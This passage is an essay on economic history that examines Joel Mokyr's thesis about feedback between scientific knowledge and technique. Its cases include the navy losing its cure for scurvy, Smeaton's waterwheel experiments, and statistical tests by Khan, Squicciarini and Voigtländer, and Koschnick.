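The Royal Navy, the largest in the world, eventually learned from experience how to nearly eliminate scurvy, using a technique that still had hardly any epistemic base. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed to India without putting into port for 23 weeks, and her crew drank a little lemon juice in their grog every day. The few men who developed scurvy soon recovered on larger doses. The physician Gilbert Blane helped persuade the Admiralty to supply lemon juice to the fleet from 1795. Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted more than a thousand scurvy patients in 1780 but almost none by 1806.

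Around 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. People used the names "lemon juice" and "lime juice" almost interchangeably. Many doctors thought the acid in the juice counteracted scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so the accepted explanation gave no reason to object to the change. But West Indian limes contained much less vitamin C, and contact with air and copper during storage destroyed some of it.

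A sailor needs about 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day to avoid scurvy, and an ounce of fresh lemon juice, roughly the old naval ration, contains about 11. Juice a quarter as strong would have supplied less than 3 milligrams. Sailors got a little more from other food, especially potatoes, but the potatoes could run out on a long voyage.

Nobody noticed the failure at first, because steamships were making voyages shorter and scurvy takes months to appear. It became visible in the Arctic, where lemon juice had kept the crew of HMS *Investigator* free of scurvy for more than two years in the early 1850s. In 1875 George Nares led two ships north with lime juice aboard, and about half of his roughly 120 men developed the disease. The worst cases were on the sledging parties, most of which had left the juice behind, so the official inquiry blamed that decision and did not suspect the juice.

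The navy lost its cure for scurvy through a series of reasonable steps, even though its written instructions hardly changed. The instructions named an ingredient, but nobody knew which of its properties prevented scurvy. Suppliers therefore switched to lime juice, which matched the original in acidity, a property that did not matter. Voyages then became shorter, which removed the only test of whether the juice worked. When lime juice failed, doctors could not tell whether they had a bad batch or a bad remedy, and a growing number decided that citrus had never worked.

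By the 1890s some doctors thought scurvy was food poisoning from tainted meat. Bacteriology, which had just helped canners, contributed to this mistake. Bacteriologists had traced one disease after another to a germ or a poison, so a disease caused by the absence of something was hard to imagine. On Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition (1901–1904), the doctors inspected tins of food for taint. The men got scurvy anyway, and recovered after they began eating fresh seal meat.

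Progress resumed by accident in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, two researchers in what is now Oslo, were studying beriberi, a different disease that affected Norwegian sailors. They fed guinea pigs on grain and bread, and the animals developed scurvy. Fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented it. Guinea pigs, like humans, cannot make their own vitamin C, but most animals can, including rats, which would not have developed scurvy in the same experiment.

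Researchers learned to measure a remedy's strength by testing it on guinea pigs. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was close to useless. Alice Henderson Smith, also at the institute, went through old naval records and traced the juice's failure to prevent scurvy to the navy's switch from lemons to limes.

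The Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated the substance that prevents scurvy in 1928, though he did not know what it was. In 1932 his group and a rival one in Pittsburgh showed that it was vitamin C, and chemists synthesised it the following year. Doctors could now prescribe a dose in milligrams, and food manufacturers could measure how much of the vitamin heating destroyed.

The history of scurvy supports a stronger claim than the one Mokyr makes about canning: a technique with a narrow base can get worse, not just stop improving. It also supports Nelson's rival view that progress is often slow because people can't see what is happening. The guinea-pig test showed that lime juice was weak fourteen years before anyone identified the vitamin, and long before biochemists learned that the body needs it to make collagen, the protein that holds tissue together. A reliable way to compare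 two juices would have been enough for the navy to keep its cure.

### How a wrong theory improved the waterwheel

Millwrights built several kinds of waterwheel. In an undershot wheel, the stream pushes paddles at the bottom. In an overshot wheel, water falls into buckets near the top, and its weight turns the wheel. A breastshot wheel takes in water at about axle height. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, draws on the historian Terry Reynolds to describe how builders used to improve their wheels. They asked questions such as "Will it work if I build it this way?", then built the wheel to find out. Traditional wheels captured about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy.

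In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent tried to calculate the maximum efficiency of an undershot wheel. Let *x* be the speed of the paddles as a fraction of the speed of the stream. Parent assumed that the push of the water is proportional to the square of the difference between the two speeds, and so to (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. Power is push multiplied by speed, so the wheel delivers a fraction *x*(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> of the stream's power. This is zero if the wheel stands still, and also if the paddles move as fast as the water, because the water then doesn't push them. The fraction is largest at *x* = 1/3, where it is 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27, or about 15 percent.

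Parent's rule would suit a single plate held in a river, but on a wheel a new paddle is always entering the water, so nearly all of the stream strikes one paddle or another. The push is then proportional to the difference in speed, not its square. The fraction becomes 2*x*(1 − *x*), the best speed is half that of the stream, and the limit is 50 percent. Jean-Charles de Borda published this correction in 1767, more than sixty years after Parent's calculation.

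Meanwhile, experts disagreed about which type of waterwheel was better. Bernard Forest de Bélidor, a French engineer, rated undershot wheels six times as effective as overshot ones. John Desaguliers, an experimenter in London, thought a good overshot mill needed only a tenth of the water to do the same work as an undershot mill. A mill owner who consulted both could not have told from their advice which wheel to build.

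In 1752 and 1753, the English engineer John Smeaton set out to settle the question with a model wheel two feet across. He kept the water at a steady level with a hand pump, ran it onto the wheel and measured how quickly the wheel could lift a weight. He then varied the load, the height of the water and the opening of the sluice, and corrected his results for friction. He published the experiments in 1759.

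Smeaton found that an undershot wheel worked best when its paddles moved at between a third and a half of the speed of the water, and that it could deliver about a third of the water's power, more than twice Parent's limit. An overshot wheel did about twice as much work with the same water and fall. An undershot wheel loses much of the water's energy to splashing and turbulence when the water hits the paddles, and an overshot wheel avoids most of this loss. Smeaton therefore preferred overshot wheels where the fall was high enough, and built breastshot wheels where it was not.

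Koschnick, following Reynolds, names Christopher Polhem in Sweden and Antoine de Parcieux in France as other engineers who took their questions from unsettled debates in physics. Polhem began his trials shortly before Parent published, so Parent's theory cannot have prompted them. The early predictions were usually wrong, but they gave the engineers a definite place to start. The best later designs, including Smeaton's breastshot wheel, overshot wheels and Jean-Victor Poncelet's undershot wheel, reached efficiencies of 60 to 80 percent. Poncelet designed his wheel in the 1820s with curved blades, so that water entered with little shock and left with little speed. He relied on Borda's theory, so part of the gain came from a correct explanation.

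The rise from 30–40 percent to 60–80 percent overstates how much was new, because it compares ordinary old wheels with the best later ones. Overshot wheels were already ancient in Smeaton's day, and one of his main contributions was showing owners which familiar type to choose and how fast to run it. Builders also began using iron parts, which let them make larger, stronger wheels.

Parent's theory was wrong, but it was useful because Smeaton could test it by measurement. It identified the ratio of the wheel's speed to the water's as the thing to vary, predicted that one third would be best, and gave a figure for the power a wheel should deliver. Smeaton got more than twice that figure, so his results exposed an error in the theory as well as showing how the wheel performed. Someone who had only tried different wheels, with no prediction to compare them against, would not have known which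 results were surprising.

Other false theories did harm. Koschnick mentions builders who enlarged ships and bridges by multiplying every dimension equally, before Galileo explained in 1638 why this makes large structures weak. Gay-Lussac's theory of oxidation led canners to seek a better vacuum, and the belief that acid cured scurvy let the navy accept limes in place of lemons. How quickly people could test a theory may explain much of why some false theories did more harm than others. Smeaton could check a prediction on his model in a day, but a canner might wait weeks for a tin to swell, and the navy needed a long voyage.

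### How far three chosen cases can go

Canning, like aspirin, contradicts the crude version of the thesis, because canned food became much cheaper before canners used any bacteriology. But the cases also show that scientific understanding can help in the way Mokyr describes. The figures for clam spores make it hard to believe that prolonged boiling would have worked just as well.

These three cases cannot show how often this happens. Mokyr chose canning because it illustrates his argument, and historians remember lime juice and Smeaton's wheel partly because each story ends with an explanation. A technique that improved for a century without being explained makes a duller story, as does a discovery that explained a technique but changed nothing. Koschnick raises the same doubt about the standard examples from eighteenth-century industry, and tries to avoid the problem by analysing about 300,000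 English book titles and patent descriptions.

Three histories also can't separate the effect of understanding from the effects of everything that changed alongside it. Russell had pressure retorts that earlier canners lacked, and Smeaton's successors had better iron. Isolating the effect of bacteriology would require a second canning industry with the same retorts and gauges but no knowledge of spores. That industry might have reached 242°F a few years later by raising the pressure whenever peas spoiled. It would have had more trouble with clams, because canners who boiled them for a day had no reason to expect that ten minutes at a higher temperature would work.

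## How did science and technology come to feed each other?

Pasteur knew of Appert's work on preserving food, and canners eventually used Pasteur's. Mokyr thinks exchanges like this explain why invention continued after 1800. In his account, eighteenth-century Europeans set out to explain techniques and to make the explanations easy to find. In the nineteenth century, better explanations began to improve techniques, which in turn helped people explain more.

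### The Industrial Enlightenment

Mokyr calls the eighteenth-century movement the Industrial Enlightenment, to distinguish it from the philosophical Enlightenment of Hume and Kant. Its members wanted to know which techniques worked and why. They admired Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher who argued in 1620 that people could command nature only by obeying it. Mokyr (2024), in *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*, finds two aims in Bacon's programme. The first was to study the parts of nature that mattered to practical fields such as medicine, manufacturing and navigation. The second was to make the results as cheap and easy to reach as possible, which meant classifying knowledge as well as publishing it.

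Scientists struggled to explain techniques. William Cullen, a Scottish physician and chemist, lectured in English to his medical students, and people from the chemical trades also attended. He and his colleagues worked on purifying salt for fish curers and on bleaching cloth with lime. Cullen was confident that chemical theory would guide such trades, but as late as 1790 chemists could not tell manufacturers why colours faded or why some fabrics took dye better than others. Mokyr accepts that the new chemical techniques mostly arrived in the mid-nineteenth century.

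Investigators described what they could not explain. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, stresses "counting, classifying, cataloguing". Experimenters measured and tabulated the thermal, chemical and electrical properties of materials long before they understood them. Such a table saves an engineer from repeating the measurements, but it helps only with the materials listed, so it widens a technique's epistemic base less than an explanation would.

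### How access became cheaper

Part of the access cost of knowledge is checking whether it is right. Checking became easier in the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers began to publish their methods along with their results. The Royal Society in London took the motto *nullius in verba*, "on no one's word". Mokyr argues that this scepticism made outsiders more willing to trust published findings, because they could assume that experts had already tested them. Researchers gave their results away in return for reputation. Claude Berthollet, the French chemist who invented chlorine bleaching, freely explained the process to James Watt and declined Watt's offer to secure a British patent for it.

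Encyclopedias made knowledge easier to find. Denis Diderot, co-editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, wanted someone to leave the academies, "go down to the workshops" and write up what the artisans did. The Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris published its own survey of French crafts, with 13,500 pages of text and more than 1,800 plates. Michael Faraday, who left school early and became one of the great experimenters of the nineteenth century, first became interested in electricity after reading an encyclopedia article.

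These books did not always reach the people who could have used them. The *Encyclopédie* sold mainly to landowners and did not cover steam engines or cotton-spinning machinery. Mokyr says only that its contents leaked down to artisans and manufacturers. Patents were public in principle but hard to consult. After 1734 British inventors routinely had to file a written description, but according to Koschnick it might be in any of three offices, and a searcher had to know the patentee's name. Nobody printed the important patents until 1794.

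Mokyr blames much of the earlier stagnation on the social distance between "savants", who knew things, and "fabricants", who made things. Learned societies brought the two together to discuss matters such as the best pumps for draining mines. Mokyr cites an estimate that 10,000 to 12,000 men belonged to societies concerned at least partly with science during the eighteenth century. Many local societies in Germany admitted farmers, artisans and gardeners. The Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, awarded more than 6,200 prizes in its first thirty years. It refused to consider anyone who had taken out a patent because it regarded patents as monopolies.

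Sometimes the savant and the fabricant were the same person, so knowledge did not have to pass from one to the other. Humphry Davy, the leading British chemist of his day, invented a safety lamp for miners. However, George Stephenson, a railway engineer with little education, designed a similar lamp at about the same time, and Mokyr concedes that it is unclear how much of Davy's science the lamp required.

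Easy access to scientific knowledge mattered most to inventors who knew little science themselves. Thomas Edison, for example, could employ Francis Upton, a mathematical physicist, and read the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz on acoustics in translation. Nobody has measured how much easier access became. The societies' membership and prize numbers show that many people wanted useful knowledge, but not how much time or money the societies saved them.

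### Puzzles from pumps and engines

Mokyr describes a feedback loop in which propositional knowledge improves techniques and techniques enlarge propositional knowledge. Techniques do this partly by giving scientists puzzles, which the economist Nathan Rosenberg called focusing devices.

The suction pump is an early example. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a pump could raise water to any height, but pumps failed above about 10 metres. Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643 explained why. The air outside pushes the water up the pipe and can support only a column of that height. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, and Denis Papin later built a model steam engine. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr used the sequence from Torricelli to Papin to show science feeding back into technology.

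Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 condensed steam beneath a piston so that the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Its builders had to know that air exerts pressure, but they did not need a theory of heat. A century later, different engine designs got very different amounts of work from the same amount of coal, and nobody knew how much was possible. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up the problem in 1824 after comparing a high-pressure engine with a low-pressure one of Watt's type. He concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates.

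Physicists later expressed this result as a formula. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub> of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 16 percent. Steam at 140°C, which needs a higher pressure, raises it to 24 percent. Real engines converted much less, but engineers could now see that raising the steam temperature would help and how much they might gain.

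Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine without being used up. James Joule, who was interested in how economically electric motors could run, showed that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius reconciled Joule's finding with Carnot's, and by 1850 thermodynamics had emerged as a new branch of physics. William Rankine, a Scottish engineer and physicist, then made it usable for engineers in his *Manual of the Steam Engine* (1859), which Mokyr credits with many improvements to engines.

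Access to knowledge was also important. French readers at first ignored Carnot's book, which reached Britain second-hand and in translation. It was better received there because builders of very large engines in Manchester and Glasgow wanted theoretical guidance.

Mokyr repeats a remark by the physicist John Ziman that mathematicians such as Laplace or Lagrange could easily have derived the conservation of energy from Newton's mechanics, but that it took engineers' cost accounting to bring it to light. If so, theorists already had the facts they needed, and the steam engine gave them a reason to think about the problem. The remark holds better for purely mechanical energy than for heat, because nobody could calculate from Newton's laws how much heat a given amount of work produces. Joule had to measure it.

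The feedback between science and technology was also slow. Rankine's manual appeared 147 years after Newcomen's engine, and by then Watt and others had made the steam engine far more efficient without thermodynamics.

### Instruments and germ theory

Techniques also enlarge propositional knowledge by letting people observe what their senses cannot detect. The historian of science Derek Price called this "artificial revelation". After Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery in 1800, for example, Davy and other chemists used its current to split compounds and isolate several elements.

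Mokyr's favourite example is the microscope. A simple lens bends light too strongly near its edge, so the rays do not meet at a single point. It also bends blue light more than red, which surrounds objects with coloured fringes. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, an amateur optician, worked out how to combine lenses so that these errors largely cancelled out. According to Mokyr, his method cut average image distortion from 19 percent to 3 percent.

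Biologists could now see cells and bacteria clearly. Mokyr holds that this eventually enabled Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and their followers to establish the germ theory of disease. In his view, it is arguably the discovery that has done most for human welfare. The theory led to many new techniques for preventing and treating disease, and to further laboratory tools, such as the dish for growing bacteria that Koch's assistant R. J. Petri invented in 1887.

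The microscope was only part of the explanation, however, because biologists also needed well-designed experiments. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had seen bacteria in the 1670s through tiny single lenses that few others could match, but this did not lead him to a germ theory. Three decades passed between Lister's lenses and Pasteur's work on spontaneous generation, the supposed emergence of living things from non-living matter. Pasteur's best-known experiments against that idea used flasks with bent necks. Boiled broth stayed clear in them even though air could enter, because dust and germs settled in the bend.

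Instruments can also mislead. Koschnick gives the example of early telescopes, which made stars look like small discs. Some astronomers thought the discs were real and argued against a sun-centred universe because it would require the stars to be implausibly large.

### Working techniques as tests of belief

When a technique succeeds or fails in public, it can make people more confident in the belief behind it or discredit that belief. The potter Josiah Wedgwood thought his experiments with clay and glazes tested the theories of his friend, the chemist Joseph Priestley. When campaigns against mosquitoes reduced yellow fever and malaria, they gave doctors strong evidence that insects carried these diseases.

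Flight is a clearer case because so many experts had been wrong. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought that a flying machine could carry nothing heavier than an insect. Wilbur Wright once said gloomily that people would not fly for a thousand years. The Wright brothers' success in 1903 convinced almost everyone that flight was possible and encouraged research into why wings work. By 1918 the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl had shown how to calculate lift and drag, which earlier designers had to measure for each wing shape. Engineers still used trial and error for landing gear and for the rivets that held an aeroplane's body together.

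A technique's success does not always reveal why it works, as the draining of malarial swamps showed, and it does not always persuade people to adopt the technique. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands, but his advice was slow to spread. According to the Nobel Prize background paper, his advice might have had an effect sooner if he could have shown that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

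### How strong does the loop have to be?

Mokyr compares the change after 1800 to a phase transition, such as water freezing, in which a gradual change in conditions suddenly alters how a system behaves. He adds that positive feedback produces such a shift only if it is strong enough.

A pair of equations can show what "strong enough" means. They are a simple illustration and not Mokyr's own. Let *P* be the stock of propositional knowledge and *T* the stock of techniques. Each year, techniques add *aT* to knowledge and knowledge adds *bP* to techniques. People also forget or lose a fraction *d* of each stock:

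- yearly change in *P* = *aT* − *dP*
- yearly change in *T* = *bP* − *dT*

Suppose both stocks settle into growing at the same rate, *g*. Then (*g* + *d*)*P* = *aT* and (*g* + *d*)*T* = *bP*. Multiplying these equations and cancelling *P* and *T* gives (*g* + *d*)<sup>2</sup> = *ab*, so *g* = √(*ab*) − *d*. Growth sustains itself only if *ab* is greater than *d*<sup>2</sup>. With *d* at 0.02, *ab* has to exceed 0.0004:

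| *a* (techniques to knowledge) | *b* (knowledge to techniques) | *ab* | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −1.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | +1.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.00016 | −0.7% |

The last row describes a society whose scholars learn a great deal from workshops but contribute very little in return. Although *a* is much higher than in the growing society, both stocks still shrink in the long run, because a strong link in one direction cannot make up for a weak one in the other. The decline would be hard to notice at first. If both stocks start at 100, knowledge roughly doubles over the first 45 years while techniques fall by half. Knowledge starts to shrink only after that.

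In a society below the threshold, a burst of inventions raises *T* for a while, but the long-run growth rate stays negative. This resembles what Mokyr thinks happened to the inventions of the fifteenth century. To rise above the threshold, a society has to strengthen the links or lose less of what it knows. Easier access would strengthen both links, and printing would reduce losses. If *d* fell from 0.02 to 0.01, even the lopsided society would grow, by about 0.3 percent a year.

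The equations leave out lucky finds, and a small, steady supply of these would let a society below the threshold level off instead of declining towards nothing. They also leave out diminishing returns, so growth continues forever once it starts. Mokyr believes that feedback before the eighteenth century was sometimes negative, for instance when builders made mistakes by following a false theory, but the equations allow only weak positive feedback. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *d*, and Koschnick's statistical test of whether the loop existed estimates different quantities.

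Historians also disagree about what started the loop. Rosenberg and Price argued that technology mostly drove science. Mokyr replies that both may have depended on a third factor, which he identifies as the Enlightenment. In terms of the equations, he thinks the Enlightenment raised *a* and *b* together.

### Modern instruments and AI

In his Nobel lecture of 8 December 2025, Mokyr argued that the feedback loop between science and technology is still running and "possibly diverges", meaning it may have no upper limit. He pointed to X-ray crystallography, which uses the way atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays to work out how they are arranged. It has contributed to more than twenty Nobel prizes, and Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA. His more recent examples include better telescopes and microscopes, fast computers, and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes.

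In the published version of the lecture, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes, Mokyr gave more detail about how lasers help researchers in very different fields. Physicists used lasers in 2015 to detect gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted about a century earlier. Archaeologists use them to survey sites, and a Mars rover uses one to analyse rocks.

Mokyr was answering economists such as Robert Gordon, who think inventors have already made most of the easy inventions. He acknowledged some evidence for their view, including Eroom's law, the long rise in the cost of developing a new drug. But he argued that science puts harder inventions within reach, and that these may be better than the easy ones.

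In his lecture, Mokyr presented AI as the newest of these aids to research. He asked whether it might be "the mother of all" general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. He then showed a paragraph praising AI as a research assistant and said that ChatGPT had written it in less than 20 seconds. His examples included the study of proteins, the reading of medical scans, battery development, and GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. Most of these show a technique adding to knowledge, but to show the whole loop he would also have to trace how that knowledge led to better techniques.

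He has since explained more clearly why he expects AI to help. In November 2026, a host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* asked him what would follow if AI mainly repeated what people already know. Mokyr replied that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can combine only ideas they know about. This argument is about access costs, and it makes AI more like an encyclopedia than a microscope, since Lister's lenses showed biologists things that no library contained. An AI system that designed or ran new experiments would contribute more to the loop between science and technology than this argument requires.

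Mokyr worries more about politics than about running out of ideas. He told his Nobel audience that innovation needs rewards for people who challenge accepted views, an open market for ideas, freedom of movement, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. He sees populism, hostility to immigrants and disinformation as threats to these conditions, and fears that institutions may adapt too slowly as technology speeds up. CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a business school's summary of a speech he gave in Shanghai in March 2026, describes AI as already strengthening the loop between science and technology, but warns that political and social changes could still undermine the conditions for progress.

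## Did better understanding cause the Industrial Revolution?

Science did not produce the famous inventions of the late eighteenth century, and Mokyr accepts that few important inventions, before or after 1800, came directly from scientific discoveries. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Scientific Revolution, the Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* (2017), a blog post, quotes a description of the first Industrial Revolution as having "little or no scientific base", and dates the regular use of science in new technology from about 1870. Mokyr thinks that a much broader body of knowledge about nature, and easier access to it, kept invention going after it had started, but this claim is harder to test.

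### How much Mokyr concedes

In his 2007 reply to critics, Mokyr writes that natural philosophers of the time "did not know enough and lacked the tools" to solve most practical problems quickly. Many early inventions, especially in textiles, came from dexterity, intuition and experience. The first successes were on relatively easy problems, where people could make progress "even without a wide epistemic base".

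This concession makes the thesis much narrower than a reader might assume. A wide epistemic base cannot have caused the invention of the early spinning machines if their inventors worked without one. It could still explain why improvement continued into the 1820s and beyond, which is what Mokyr most wants to explain.

By 1790 chemical theory had done little to guide the practical trades, despite William Cullen's promise that it would. The main exception was chlorine bleaching. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered the gas in 1774, and Berthollet was bleaching cloth with it about ten years later. But chemists thought chlorine was a compound of oxygen until Humphry Davy argued in 1810 that it was an element, and by then bleachers had been using it for twenty years.

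Understanding took even longer to improve steelmaking. In 1786 Berthollet and two colleagues, Gaspard Monge and Alexandre Vandermonde, showed that the properties of steel depend on how much carbon it contains. During the French Revolution the government had them write a 34-page pamphlet on steelmaking and distributed 15,000 copies. By the 1820s British reference works were repeating the finding. Yet cheap steel arrived only in the 1850s, with Henry Bessemer and Robert Mushet. Mokyr replies that progress would have been hard without the discovery. This is plausible, because Bessemer's process burned the carbon out of molten iron and Mushet's remedy was to put a measured amount back. But although the knowledge was correct and easy to obtain, about seventy years passed before it brought large-scale benefits.

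Farming benefited even less. Davy lectured on soil chemistry and published *Elements of Agricultural Chemistry* in 1813, while admitting that the subject was "still in its infancy". Mokyr thinks it very doubtful that such books raised harvests in the short run. He values them mainly as evidence that people believed knowledge would make them richer, and kept believing it despite years of disappointing results.

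### Wages, dignity and skill

*Thinkers and Tinkerers*, a review in The New Republic, observed that Mokyr does not present knowledge as the only cause of the Industrial Revolution. Several rival accounts, however, give it only a small role.

The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the inventions to prices. Labour in eighteenth-century Britain was expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers or burned coal paid for themselves there before they did elsewhere. If a machine costs £30 a year to own and run and replaces one worker, an owner who pays that worker £40 a year saves £10 by installing it, but an owner who pays £20 loses £10. Two countries with the same knowledge could therefore end up with very different factories.

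Allen's account covers improvement as well as invention. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth using mainly at coal mines. Engineers gradually cut the fuel they needed, until engines were worth buying even where coal was expensive. In his account, the engineers could do this without thermodynamics, because they needed only a good reason to keep tinkering and a way to measure the coal.

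High wages give people a reason to look for a machine, but Allen's account also depends on someone being able to build one. Mokyr and his collaborators also argue that British workers earned more partly because they produced more. If a worker earns twice as much and produces twice as much, replacing that output by machine saves no more than it would elsewhere. Mokyr considers Britain's engineers, instrument makers and millwrights the best anywhere on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and credits apprenticeship with training them.

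Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, attributes the Industrial Revolution mainly to a change in what people admired. She argues that the Dutch and then the British began to respect merchants and inventors and left them free to try new things, so far more people tried. McCloskey thinks science contributed little until much later. Mokyr agrees that beliefs "mattered a great deal", and gives political ideas an important place in his own explanation. The two disagree about whether more people trying would have been enough. If tinkerers face diminishing returns while the epistemic base stays the same, the inventors McCloskey describes should have run out of improvements. If tinkerers don't face diminishing returns, McCloskey can explain continued progress without a growing epistemic base.

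Historians of craft skill raise a related objection. In an exchange in *History of Science*, Maxine Berg argued that Mokyr had given artisans too little credit. By Mokyr's account, she thinks that skilled workers who moved around Europe, imitating and adapting one another's products, started a self-sustaining process of improvement. He concedes that *The Gifts of Athena* did not present artisans as a driving force, and that it may have focused too much on a small elite when describing how knowledge spread. But he points out that artisans had already been moving around Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries without setting off an industrial revolution, so something must have been different after 1750.

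That reply is less decisive than Mokyr makes it sound. It shows that artisans alone were not enough, but the new element could as easily have been the prices Allen emphasizes, or the growing respect for inventors McCloskey describes, as knowledge.

In the same exchange, Kristine Bruland asked how a society selects the knowledge that it turns into techniques. Mokyr calls this "among the hardest problems in economic history" and does not claim to have solved it. Without an answer, his theory can explain why a technique was possible but not why anyone developed it. Bruland also doubted that resistance to new techniques always does harm. Mokyr agrees that a society with no resistance would waste a great deal on failed experiments, but he thinks most resistance was self-serving and harmful. Even useful techniques could spread slowly. Thirty years after the invention of the Falcon loom, which wove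 patterns from punched cards, fewer than 1 percent of weavers in Lyon were using it.

Cormac Ó Gráda reviewed the evidence in 2016 and was sceptical about the role of science. Khan (2018), in *Human capital, knowledge and economic development*, quotes his view that learned societies made science respectable but did little to spread it. According to Koschnick (2023), in *On the Shoulders of Science*, Ó Gráda also questioned how many industrialists had ties to scientific circles. He gives more weight to precise measurement, which instrument makers passed on to the builders of machinery. A millwright could learn from the makers of telescopes and clocks how to cut a gear accurately without necessarily gaining any scientific understanding.

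To support his thesis, Mokyr points out that growth took off at the end of the Enlightenment and afterwards, and only in countries exposed to it. He admits that "such correlations do not constitute proof", since these countries had much else in common. Several economists have therefore looked for evidence on a smaller scale by comparing inventors, towns, counties and books.

### How many inventors had studied science?

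Khan compiled a list of about 440 notable British inventors from biographical dictionaries and matched them to their patents. The table gives the share who had studied science or engineering after leaving school, and the average number of patents held by scientists and by other inventors. For the patent comparison, Khan counted inventors as scientists if they had a scientific education, appeared in a dictionary of scientists or belonged to the Royal Society.

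| Date of first invention | Studied science | Studied engineering | Patents per scientist | Patents per other inventor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1820 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 1821–1851 | 18.8% | 2.7% | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| 1852–1870 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 1871–1890 | 33.3% | 25.4% | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Nine out of ten notable inventors before 1820 had no scientific education beyond school. Inventors who were scientists held slightly more patents, but the comparison for that period includes only 35 of them, so the difference may not mean much. Khan concludes that a background in science added little to an inventor's output until at least 1870. This is close to Mokyr's own date, but Khan draws a different lesson from it. Khan suggests that developing countries today may gain more by encouraging ordinary people to adapt techniques than by paying for expensive scientific training.

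Khan also doubts that the later rise in educated inventors reflects the value of their education. More than half of the inventors with scientific or engineering credentials came from elite or professional families, compared with a quarter of the others. A university degree may therefore have been a sign of money and connections. After 1820, most American inventors with degrees came from outside the elite, while in Britain the pattern barely changed.

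Khan's data also suggest that inventors responded to incentives. In 1852 the British government made patents cheaper and easier to obtain, and notable inventors, both scientists and non-scientists, then took out more of them. That fits Allen's and McCloskey's explanations better than one centred on knowledge, though cheaper patents may have led inventors to register more of what they would have invented anyway.

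One of Khan's figures does support Mokyr. Between 1871 and 1890, electrical and telecommunications inventions made up 55 percent of the scientists' patents but less than 10 percent of other inventors' patents. Mokyr would expect this because a person can improve a loom by watching it run, but electrical techniques have a much larger minimum epistemic base. People with training should therefore have had an advantage in electrical invention before they had one in textiles.

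Khan's study mainly tests whether inventors needed formal science, and Mokyr never said they did. Khan calls Mokyr's emphasis on the general influence of Bacon and Newton "untestable". This criticism is partly fair, because Mokyr's theory treats both a chemistry degree and a mechanic's experience as propositional knowledge, so a list of inventors' qualifications will rarely contradict it.

### Encyclopédie subscribers and English mechanics

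Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015) tried to measure knowledge by place instead of by person. They counted each French city's eighteenth-century subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, relative to its population, as a sign of how many residents were interested in science and technology. Cities with more subscribers per resident grew faster once France began to industrialise. Cities with higher literacy were already better off, but literacy did not predict how much they grew afterwards.

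To find out why, Squicciarini and Voigtländer used British patents to identify industries with a lot of new technology, and a French survey of firms from the 1840s to compare productivity. The advantage of places with many subscribers appeared in the industries where technology was changing. This supports Mokyr's view that what a small, well-informed group knew mattered more than the education of the whole population.

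This evidence is indirect. A subscription shows that someone was curious and could afford an expensive set of books, but not that anyone in town learned a technique from them. Khan warns that such comparisons between places may not reveal causes. Khan also found, in separate data on the Society of Arts, that the society's activities had little or no effect on the course of invention. The French result also fits McCloskey's view, since a city with many subscribers probably admired inventors too.

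Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) made a similar comparison across the counties of England. They found that the counties that industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s had begun with low wages and a good supply of mechanical skill. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little about which counties industrialised.

Low wages in the industrialising counties are a difficulty for Allen's theory, which implies that labour-saving machines should appear first where wages were highest. He could answer that the theory compares Britain with other countries, and that British wages could be high overall even if they were lower in Lancashire than in the south. The finding about coal may have a similar explanation, since canals and coastal ships could carry coal to counties that had none.

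This study attributes industrial growth to competence, which is a problem for Mokyr's own theory. A county with many good millwrights and clockmakers certainly had people who could carry out instructions. It may also have had some who could write better ones, because a clockmaker knows a good deal about how brass and steel behave. But a count of skilled workers cannot separate these two abilities, so the study supports Mokyr's account of why industry grew where it did more than his account of why techniques kept improving.

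### Koschnick's test of the feedback loop

Koschnick, who thanks Mokyr for encouragement and advice, ran the first statistical test of the feedback loop itself. If propositional knowledge and techniques improve each other, works on technique that borrow from recent science should tend to be more innovative than those that do not, and so should scientific works that borrow from recent work on technique. Mokyr's account implies that neither pattern held in the seventeenth century and that both emerged during the eighteenth.

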